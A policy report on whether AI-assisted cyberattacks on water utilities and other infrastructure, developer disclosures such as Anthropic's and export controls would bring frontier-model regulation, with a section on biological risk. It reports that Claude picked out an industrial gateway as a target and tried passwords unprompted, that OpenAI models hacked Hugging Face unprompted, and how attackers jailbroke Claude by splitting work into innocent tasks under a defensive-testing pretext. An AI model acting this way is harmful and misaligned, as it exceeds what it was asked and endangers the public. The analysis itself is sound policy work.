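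The hackers targeted programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that open valves and run pumps. CISA reported that the hackers changed passwords to lock operators out, and that some utilities had to operate manually for long periods and tell customers to boil their water. Many of the controllers were accessible from the internet, and some still had their factory passwords.

Even without AI, hackers can cause trouble that the public notices. AI lets more people do it, and perhaps lets them attack better-defended targets. The UK AI Security Institute tests how well models can attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 a model got through its small, weakly defended network for the first time. On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network, which had no deliberately planted weakness, in every completed run. The conditions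 favoured the models because nobody was defending the network, the safeguards were off and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start.

Real attackers have used commercial models too. Between December 2025 and February 2026, somebody broke into the systems of nine Mexican government bodies, including the water utility that serves Monterrey, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign*. The security firm Gambit uncovered the campaign and brought in Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, to study the breach at the water utility. They found evidence that the attacker had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*.

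Claude did much of the work in Monterrey. It wrote and kept improving a 17,000-line program for the attacker. According to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), it also identified a gateway to the utility's industrial controls as a valuable target without being asked to look for one. Claude then suggested trying common passwords on the gateway, and tried them. None worked, and the attacker never reached the controls.

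An AI-assisted attack that cuts off some people's water or power for a few hours seems close to certain within a year or two, if it hasn't happened already. Killing people this way is harder. Operators can often switch to manual control, and one told McLaughlin that poisoning a water supply remotely might be difficult, though a hacker could perhaps burst a pipe by varying the pressure. A long winter blackout or a failure at a chemical plant would be much worse than anything in July, but much less likely in a given year.

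### Whether AI had a part in the water attacks

No one has publicly confirmed that the hackers who stopped Braham's pump used AI. McLaughlin's detailed account, from 12 August, attributes the break-ins to exposed devices and weak passwords. A week later five federal agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that hackers were using AI to write attack programs for a common family of Siemens controllers and disguising the programs as ordinary monitoring tools. The agencies thought the hackers were mainly exploring their targets and preparing for later attacks, but didn't name a culprit or an AI model, or connect the programs to the July outages.

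Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* calls a link between the attacks it describes and the water attacks likely. In Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026), Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks had "medium confidence" that the same group was behind the American attacks and a break-in at a British power plant, which reportedly shut for four days. His guess about who the hackers were is little evidence of what tools they used.

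Even the hackers' nationality was in dispute. Many experts suspected Iran, which was at war with the United States, and *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) treats the attacks as Iranian. CyberScoop's *AI-fueled attacks pose 'active threat' to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn* also reports that the government had blamed Iran, but CPO Magazine's *CISA* describes that attribution as unofficial. President Trump rejected it, saying "I think I blame it on Minnesota because they're grossly incompetent" (quoted in *Iran Cyberattacks Against Minnesota Water Systems*, Schneier, 2026). A government will struggle to establish which chatbot helped the hackers when it can't agree on where they came from.

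### What Colonial Pipeline led to

Colonial Pipeline carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021 it found that a criminal group called DarkSide had encrypted its business computers and was demanding a ransom. The company shut the whole pipeline as a precaution. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and petrol stations across the Southeast ran dry before the pipeline restarted five days later. Colonial paid about $4.4 million. The hackers had got in with a single password, through an old remote-access account that didn't require a second proof of identity.

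Twenty days after the attack, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security as well as airport screening, issued a directive requiring the most important pipeline operators to report cyberattacks to CISA within 12 hours and to appoint a security coordinator who could be reached at any time. Until then, the TSA had relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines. A second directive, in July, ordered the operators to protect themselves against ransomware and prepare recovery plans. Operators complained that it was too rigid, and a year later the TSA gave them more choice over how to meet its goals.

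Congress acted more slowly but covered more than pipelines. In March 2022 President Biden signed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. By then, other attacks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had added to the pressure to act. The law left the details to CISA, which took another two years to propose them.

The government also pursued the hackers. The Justice Department recovered most of the bitcoin that Colonial had paid, and the State Department offered up to $10 million for information on DarkSide's leaders. In January 2022 Russia arrested several members of another ransomware gang, one of whom, according to American officials, had carried out the Colonial attack. The federal pipeline safety regulator proposed fining Colonial nearly $1 million, partly for poor planning for a manual restart.

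### Why the software makers were left alone

None of these duties fell on the companies whose software Colonial used. The software had worked as intended, because the hackers logged in with a real password. Colonial could have stopped them by closing an unused account. The TSA already had power over Colonial, while no agency was in charge of the security of commercial software in general. The makers of the ransomware did deserve blame, but they were the criminals themselves.

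The closest thing to a rule on software makers was an executive order that Biden signed five days after the attack, which set security standards for software sold to the federal government. Officials had been working on it since December 2020, when Russian spies were found to have hidden malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds. Even though a supplier's own product had let the SolarWinds attackers in, the government set rules only for its own suppliers. Two years later the Biden administration asked Congress to make software companies liable for insecure products, but Congress did not.

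The EU has gone further with its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which will require makers of software and connected devices to build in security and fix flaws. Most of these duties apply from December 2027. The act shows that legislators can write such a law, but it isn't evidence that a single attack would produce one, because it grew out of years of concern about insecure products.

The hackers behind the water attacks used equally basic weaknesses, but the water sector has no equivalent of the TSA. RedState's *Iran-Linked Hackers Are Targeting America's Water Systems* (2026), a partisan commentary, notes that the Safe Drinking Water Act gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) no authority to set cybersecurity standards. Under Biden, the EPA tried to require basic precautions but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it. The first response in 2026 was therefore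 a bill. *'Frightening' cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026) describes the Water Cyber Shield Act, which Democratic Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced on 10 August. It would let the EPA make utilities fix the weaknesses it finds. Republicans and the industry have long resisted such rules, and Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the relevant Senate committee, said utilities needed more resources.

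In both cases the policy debate was about the infrastructure's operator. The August warning was about controllers made by Siemens, but the agencies' advice was mostly for the controllers' owners. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), an opinion article by three security experts, names advanced AI tools as part of the threat, but it proposes stronger defences for large utilities, hands-on help for small ones and federal support.

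### The five steps for an AI-assisted attack

Suppose hackers use a frontier model to cut off the water in a city of 500,000 people for a week, and several hospital patients die. Such an event is less likely than another Braham but quite possible.

The second step is harder. Security researchers can often tell that AI probably wrote some code from its style or the speed at which new versions appear. These clues don't identify the model, and a skilled programmer could have written the same code. The best evidence is the conversation between the attacker and the model, which normally exists only on the attacker's computers and in the developer's logs. The Monterrey investigators knew what the attacker had and hadn't asked Claude to do, but the public knows far less about Minnesota. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no developer has logs of the conversation.

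A developer that finds such a conversation may not have to report it in the United States. New York's RAISE Act treats a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it may not cover an attack in which a hacker directs the model, however many people are harmed. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice have promised to report serious disruptions of critical infrastructure, so a developer's role is more likely to become known after an attack in Europe.

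The third step is blame, which goes first to the attacker. In the bank-hacking experiments, the man who ordered the hack received the highest blame score. The utility is blamed next, especially if it ignored well-known advice. Michael Garcia, a former CISA official, told Willson that the protections missing in July were basic ones that experts had known about for decades.

A hostile government draws even more blame than a criminal, since voters may see its attack as an act of war and expect retaliation. The developer can also defend itself by arguing that a state with its own hackers would have succeeded without its AI. Axios reported that suspected Iranian hackers had studied American infrastructure for years. Partisanship can also shift blame. Trump's target, the governor of Minnesota, is a Democrat.

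The fourth step, a ready proposal, is already met, because Congress has bills for developers and a bill for utilities. The utility bill fits a cyberattack on infrastructure better. Neither kind of bill has yet reached the last step, a binding rule.

Invented numbers can illustrate which steps between an attack and regulation are least likely. Suppose a serious attack has a 20% chance of happening in a given year, investigators identify the model 15% of the time, blame then reaches the developer 20% of the time, a proposal is ready 90% of the time, and it passes 30% of the time. The chance of regulation by this route in a given year is then 0.16%. If the developer's logs made the model's role certain and its own documents raised the chance of blame to 60%, the chance of regulation would be 3.2%, twenty times as high, even though attacks were no more frequent.

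### What would turn attention to the developer

The developer's logs could lead to regulation if they showed that the hacker had asked for help with a water plant dozens of times, that the company's monitoring had flagged the account, and that nobody had closed it. A supplier of ordinary remote-access software rarely knows how attackers use it, while a company that runs a model on its own servers can read the requests and cut the user off. This is the main reason the public's treatment of Colonial's suppliers is an imperfect guide to how it would treat an AI company. Some developers voluntarily report misuse, as Anthropic did in 2025 with a state-backed campaign that used Claude. But a company looks responsible when it discloses an attack it stopped, not when its logs come out in a lawsuit after people have died.

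Knowing that its safeguards were weak would also count against the company, as ignoring test results did in the bank experiments. Frontier developers now test their models' hacking ability before release and publish much of what they find. OpenAI has rated both models that beat the UK institute's hardest network as "Critical" for cybersecurity, and the institute said its results supported the rating. After an attack, a lawyer or senator could quote the rating as proof that the company had foreseen the danger. The company would answer that it had released the model only with safeguards, so the dispute would be about how easily people could get around them.

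How the attack was done may matter most to whether regulation follows. Experts told Axios that so far AI has mainly made it quicker to exploit old weaknesses. An attacker who can log in with a factory password does not need a frontier model. It would be very different if three untrained teenagers used AI to shut down a well-run power company through a previously unknown flaw. With no foreign army or negligent utility to blame, people would ask how the teenagers had managed it. This scenario is less far-fetched than it was a year ago, because in the UK institute's tests both OpenAI models did original security research to get in.

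### The argument that defenders need the same models

Opponents of limits on models that are good at hacking will argue that defenders need those models too. The owner of a system has to find a flaw to fix it, which takes the same skill an attacker uses. If an American company withholds its best model or trains it to refuse such work, criminals can use a foreign or downloaded one while defenders go without its help. Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model for this reason after the July break-in.

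Utilities have particular reason to want the help, because most American water systems are small. One of the two operators in Cavendish, Vermont, told NPR he was "the only door" between the Iranians and the town's water. With funding from the Pentagon's research agency, Vanderbilt University is working to train AI agents that would defend water systems in real time.

The argument is weaker for a water plant than for a software company. A software company can often repair a flaw within days, but a plant may run on controllers that are decades old. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer for the city of Waco, Texas, told McLaughlin that the manufacturer has to certify each fix, that the plant may have to shut down to install it, and that sometimes no fix exists. If a model finds 200 new flaws in such equipment, the findings help an attacker at once, but the plant may not be able to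 fix the flaws for years. Many plants also have simpler work to do first. Garcia pointed out that the five agencies did not recommend AI in their August warning, only familiar steps such as installing updates and taking controllers off the internet.

In practice the argument tends to change what kind of limit is imposed. It is a strong objection to banning cyber-capable models, but it allows for giving them to vetted defenders first. Anthropic did something like this in April 2026, when it offered its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations for defensive work and held back a general release. Somebody then has to decide who counts as a defender. A large bank would surely qualify, but the two operators in Cavendish might not know they could apply. The argument is a very weak objection to incident reporting or independent audits, because neither keeps a model from anyone who needs it.

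### Three possible rules

| Result | Who has to comply | What would make it more likely | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security duties on utilities | Water, power and fuel companies | Almost any attack that the public notices | Cost to small utilities; for water, no regulator with the power |
| Restricted access to cyber-capable models | Developers, in whom they may supply | Proof that unskilled attackers relied on a particular model | Defenders want the models too |
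| General rules on frontier developers | Developers, for all serious dangers | Proof that the company knew its safeguards were weak | The attacker and the utility take most of the blame |

Duties on utilities are by far the most likely result, though even these are uncertain for water. Dragos chief executive Robert Lee told McLaughlin that he doubted another attack would be enough without leadership from senior officials. The attacks are continuing. In *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, Geller (2026) reported on 4 December that the hackers had expanded their abilities.

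Restricting access to a model would count as frontier-model regulation. It is the developer rule that best fits a cyberattack, and a government could impose it quickly. The US government briefly restricted access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, before any of that summer's attacks. But restricting access would not change the developer's testing, security or reporting.

One attack probably wouldn't be enough to produce a general rule for AI developers. An attack that followed another breakout like the one at Hugging Face might be, if legislators saw the two as a single problem. Senator Schiff is behind both the water bill, which appeared two weeks after the pump stopped in Braham, and the MONITOR Act for developers. An attack traced to a frontier model would strengthen the case for both, but the water bill doesn't depend on proving what the hackers used.

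## When developers themselves report the danger

If a developer publishes what it finds in its own logs and tests, the public learns of AI's role without a long investigation, perhaps before anyone is seriously harmed. Anthropic has published two warnings that got the US government involved, with very different results. One was about people misusing its model, and the other was about the model itself.

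### A spying campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code. On 13 November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributed the activity with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

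The hackers chose the targets, and Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion. Claude is trained to refuse such work, so the hackers split the job into small tasks that looked innocent and told Claude it worked for a security firm running defensive tests. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret. Over ten days Anthropic closed the accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

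Senator Chris Murphy responded on social media with "Guys wake the f up" and wrote that AI would "destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority the next day, according to Common Dreams. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, responded by criticising AI companies that wanted Congress to ban state AI laws, and noted that Anthropic was not one of them.

The House Committee on Homeland Security was friendlier to Anthropic. On 26 November its Republican leaders asked Anthropic, Google and the security firm Quantum Xchange to testify on 17 December (House Homeland Security Committee (2025)). CyberScoop reported that their letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, commended the company for disclosing the campaign and called the incident "a significant inflection point". The committee wanted Amodei to testify as an expert on what Chinese hackers could now do.

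No binding rule on developers followed. In April 2026 the same committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, opened an investigation with the chairman of the House committee on China, but it concerned the dangers of Chinese AI models (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)). It began with Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the coding agent Cursor. The chairmen objected that American firms were adopting Chinese open-weight models, according to the House China Select Committee. The background notes to the April announcement mention a largely autonomous cyberattack. This was apparently the one run through Claude, so the chairmen seem to have used an attack that relied on an American model to support their case against Chinese ones.

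Other developers had reported misuse before Anthropic did. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts linked to state-backed hackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and OpenAI has regularly published reports on misuse since then. About a week before Anthropic's announcement, Google described malware that used its Gemini model to rewrite the malware's own code. None of these reports seems to have led to a rule either. Anthropic's was by far the most alarming, since OpenAI had said in 2024 that its model gave hackers only limited extra help, and Google's example was still experimental. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described hostile users they had caught, and readers who accepted that description had little reason to demand a rule for developers.

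### The charge of regulatory capture

Several security experts doubted the account. Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other organisations check whether the same hackers have attacked them (heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*). Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, did not believe the hackers could get so much more out of the models than he could.

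Later events have undermined Tentler's doubt. Claude did much of the work in the Monterrey break-in, and OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face unprompted. Beaumont's complaint was fairer, because without technical evidence nobody outside Anthropic could verify how much Claude had done or whether China was responsible.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture" (The Stack), meaning companies that want rules to protect them from competitors. LeCun thought Anthropic and others were using dubious studies to scare legislators into rules that would shut out open-source rivals, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, has also accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through "fear-mongering".

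The economic part of this argument is sound. A required audit costing $5 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $5 billion, but 25% of the revenue of one earning $20 million. Makers of open-weight models would also struggle with any duty to monitor users, since they cannot see who is running their models. But California and New York avoid much of this by placing their heaviest duties on the largest developers. LeCun also had his own interest, because Meta had built its AI strategy around releasing open models.

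The charge that a developer's warning is advertising makes the disclosure less likely to lead to regulation, whether or not the charge is right. A legislator who already opposes a rule can use it to dismiss the warning, which would be much harder if the warning came from a victim.

### Mythos and the executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. The company gave it only to selected defenders, and nobody had been hurt. But the danger was in Anthropic's own product, and similar models from other companies were likely to follow.

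The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the president's executive order on AI to this announcement. The White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump signed the order on 2 June.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells officials to develop a classified way of measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that these provisions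 do not authorise mandatory licensing. Its firmest instruction is for the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

By this point, the announcement of Mythos had led to a voluntary scheme. This was still a large change for an administration that, in the same order, took credit for removing constraints on AI developers.

### Two models go offline

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to trusted partners in Anthropic's defensive programme. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models, prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)).

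The warning reached senior officials, and on Friday 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. It arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it turned both models off for everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Fable's users had lost access by about 10 pm.

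Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

Congress had passed no law on AI models that Lutnick could use, so he relied on export controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives his two legal grounds. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An existing regulation also lets the Commerce Department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

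Both grounds were weak. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In July the official in charge of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House hearing that the order had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one (S&P Global (2026)).

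The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and both models returned the next day, 19 days after they became unavailable. According to DW, Lutnick's letter said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the option of reimposing restrictions. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, computing power for government research and advance copies of its reports on misuse.

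OpenAI restricted access to a model at the government's request, without being ordered to. When it announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it gave the model only to about 20 organisations that officials had approved, *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), an analyst who had predicted that the voluntary order would turn into compulsory approval concluded that it had. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of politics, likewise calls the system licensing in all but name. The administration finished the detailed framework in early August but was still keeping it secret on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders could not work out, including which models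 it covers.

Anthropic was therefore under frontier-model regulation for 19 days. But the regulation covered only one company and rested on a letter that the government did not publish, and the secretary could lift or reimpose it at will. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after the release.

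### Why one warning led to controls and the other to praise

| | Spying campaign | Mythos announcement | Bypass of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | Anthropic | Anthropic | Amazon |
| Known victims | A handful of organisations | None | None |
| Apparent source of the danger | Chinese hackers | The model | The model and its safeguards |
| First federal response | Request to testify, after 13 days | Voluntary scheme, after about two months | Export controls, three days after release |

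The warning with actual victims produced the weakest response, most likely because there was a culprit and Congress could respond by being tougher on China. When Anthropic announced Mythos, there was no culprit, so a worried government could do little except improve its defences or control access to the model.

But blaming a foreign enemy does not always protect the developer. Lutnick's letter justified the controls by the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). The same fear had turned attention away from Anthropic in November, yet in June it was the legal reason for shutting off the company's models. The response differed because the hackers in the November case had already acted and Anthropic had closed their accounts, leaving no access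 to cut off, whereas in June officials could still try to prevent the misuse by restricting the models.

Other differences between the cases weaken this comparison. Models had improved a great deal in seven months. The first response came from legislators, who would have needed a new law, while the last came from a department that believed it already had the power to act. The FDA also didn't need a new law to issue its quick packaging rule after the Tylenol poisonings.

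Politics may also have played a part. The government had been in a dispute with Anthropic since the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes speculation that officials had singled the company out. The restriction on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggests that a grudge was not the only motive, though OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's.

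Anthropic's own warnings probably made the June order more likely. The company said weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, but nobody ordered those models offline. Officials had heard for two months that Mythos was unusually dangerous, so a small hole in the safeguards around a closely related model looked much worse to them than one in an ordinary model would have.

### Whether punishment would silence developers

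A developer that expects a warning to cost it 19 days of sales has a reason to keep the next one quiet. Suppose that reporting a problem would certainly lead to a suspension costing C, that a hidden problem would come out anyway with probability q, and that being caught would cost S. Looking only at money, the company should report if

C < q × S

If a model earned $10 million a day (an invented figure), a 19-day suspension would cost $190 million. If the company had a 30% chance of being found out, reporting the danger would save it money only if discovery would cost more than about $630 million. New York's $1 million maximum fine for a first violation hardly affects that calculation. Raising the chance of discovery to 90% would lower the threshold to about $210 million, so outside auditors, whistleblower protection and independent testers would encourage honest reporting more than a modest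 fine would.

So far there is little sign that developers have become less open. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face hack three weeks after the controls on Anthropic ended, and Anthropic disclosed its own models' break-ins nine days later. Anthropic published another report on misuse in September 2026. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and research on it, tags that report with 37 codes of the kind that Anthropic gives to the groups it tracks. But no developer had been punished for these kinds of disclosure. A better test will be whether developers stay as frank about how well their unreleased models can hack, because that kind of disclosure led to the controls.

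Staying silent would not have protected Anthropic in June, because Amazon had found the problem. Outside researchers may learn more from the case than developers do. A researcher who finds a weakness in a model's safeguards can now expect that reporting it to the government might cause millions of users to lose access to the model within days. Some will therefore tell only the developer, while a competitor might go straight to the government.

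Aviation has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. American pilots who report their own unintentional violations within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, though crimes and accidents don't qualify. An AI version could promise developers that they won't be fined or face an improvised shutdown over a problem they reported promptly and are fixing, unless the danger is immediate. Deciding what counts as immediate would still be difficult, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about that.

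### What mandatory reporting would change

A duty to report would weaken the charge of regulatory capture, because a compulsory report is harder to dismiss as a publicity stunt. It could also require companies to give the technical evidence that Beaumont found lacking, at least to officials, and it would stop a company that reports a danger from looking more dangerous than those that say nothing. Anthropic thought that hackers were probably using other frontier models in the same way, but it could not check because it can see only how people use Claude.

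The state reporting laws probably would not have required either of Anthropic's warnings. SB 53 doesn't cover ordinary espionage, and New York's RAISE Act probably doesn't cover a campaign in which people approved the main steps. Discovering that a model is very good at hacking doesn't count as an incident. SB 53 does require a report before a release, but that report may come long after the developer learns what its model can do. AI companies work with new models for weeks before the public sees them, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out, so their warnings often concern progress that the government cannot see.

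The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring developers to report capabilities. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, though that threshold usually depends on computing power rather than what the model can do. A reporting duty based on test results would have required Anthropic to tell the government about Mythos before announcing it, and its competitors to do the same when their models caught up.

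Such reports would mainly inform officials, as New York's confidential incident reports will. Anthropic has promised officials advance copies of its misuse reports, which lets them act or ask for changes before voters know about a problem, though it gives them no veto. More reporting of this kind would make sudden executive action like the June order easier. It would do much less to help a bill through Congress, where legislators respond to constituents who have heard the news.

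## A biological attack or near-miss

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report included five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody was hurt, and Anthropic did not accuse any of the scientists of intending harm. Existing frontier AI laws explicitly mention biological attacks. A real one could kill far more people than a hacked water plant, but it could also be the hardest kind of AI disaster to recognise as one.

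### How much current models help

Anthropic rates its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had judged the same of Mythos 5 in June, though with less confidence than for earlier models.

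In June 2025, OpenAI expected its next models to soon reach the high-risk tier for biology in its own framework, according to Fortune (2025). SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes independent tests of OpenAI's newest flagship model, which was still highly capable in biology but not a large improvement on its predecessors.

These ratings are judgements about what a model could do for somebody. Two experiments have measured what it does.

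*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance in a real laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to work out how to do five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half also had the best models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

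Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The AI group got further through most of the steps. After pooling the results, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource.

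The effect was much larger on problems that people can solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

The two results are compatible, because knowing what to do in a laboratory is different from being able to do it. But the laboratory trial is more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since, so it offers little reassurance about the models of December 2026. A developer blamed for an attack would still cite it.

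### What forecasters expect

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. If these annual rates stayed constant, the chance over ten years would be 3% without that AI capability and 14% with it.

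Most of the experts didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, their answers imply that the higher figure already applies, although some of them might decide instead that the test didn't measure danger well.

A separate model, in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, covers only attackers working alone. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI helped with planning and enabled many more science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. This would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. According to the paper, experts disagree about how seriously to take lone attackers.

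These estimates all rest on judgement, since there are no recorded AI-assisted epidemics to count, but they suggest that a catastrophe is unlikely in any given year. A foiled plot or a failed attempt is much more likely, and each would raise different questions about AI's role.

### A plot stopped because the developer flagged an account

Suppose a man spends weeks asking a chatbot how to make a toxin. The developer's filters flag the conversation, its staff call the FBI, and police find suspicious materials in his garage. Attribution would be very easy, because the developer has the conversation, the police have the man's computer, and a prosecutor can present the messages in court.

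A similar case, though without a biological weapon, occurred in Brazil in June 2026. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a BBC report, describes a farmer who told ChatGPT over almost two months that he wanted to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities, and police arrested him. A search turned up four bottles of unidentified substances. His lawyer said he had only been talking nonsense to a chatbot. He was released after 54 days without charge, but the investigation continued.

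The man with the toxin would take nearly all the blame, and the developer would look like a hero. California's SB 53 also wouldn't require the developer to report him, because the law's category for catastrophic risks covers only cases of actual harm.

The most natural new rule would require developers to make such reports, much as American banks must report suspicious payments. It would not govern how developers test or release models. The Brazilian case also shows a drawback, since a flagged conversation can put someone in jail for weeks before anyone knows whether he meant it.

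A developer that closed the account and told nobody would be in a much worse position if the man then carried out his plan. This could happen. *ChatGPT נפל בפח הכי פשוט*, an article in the Israeli newspaper Maariv, reports that AI models sometimes gave frighteningly accurate answers about toxins and biological weapons, and that the authorities knew nothing about it even after the accounts were blocked.

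Anthropic's five cases are the closest real examples involving biology, and they are much less clear-cut than the invented plot. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its filters blocked a request from scientists in May for help with a grant application to study changes that could make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can lead to vaccines, but the application described civilian research to be done at a military institute. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the authorities and other AI companies. The service the scientists had used to reach Claude was running again within days.

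Anthropic withheld the names, institutions and countries. That was fair to scientists who may have done nothing wrong, but it left the public with nobody to be angry at and little to check. One X user complained that nobody could verify Anthropic's claims (The National, 2026). Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense who read the report before its release, thought it showed weapons developers at work. He wanted only trusted researchers to have access to models this capable (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

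### A failed release

In the second kind of event, the planner gets the help he wants and releases a biological agent, but it doesn't work or makes only a few people ill. A failed release can go unnoticed. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but the strain was harmless and nobody fell ill. Investigators learned what had happened only after the cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 led to arrests.

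Once police have a suspect, though, they search his phone, and they may tell the public about his chatbot use themselves. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* opens with a teenager in Montreal whom police suspected of planning a school attack. The police said publicly that he had allegedly used AI, but kept most other details of the case secret.

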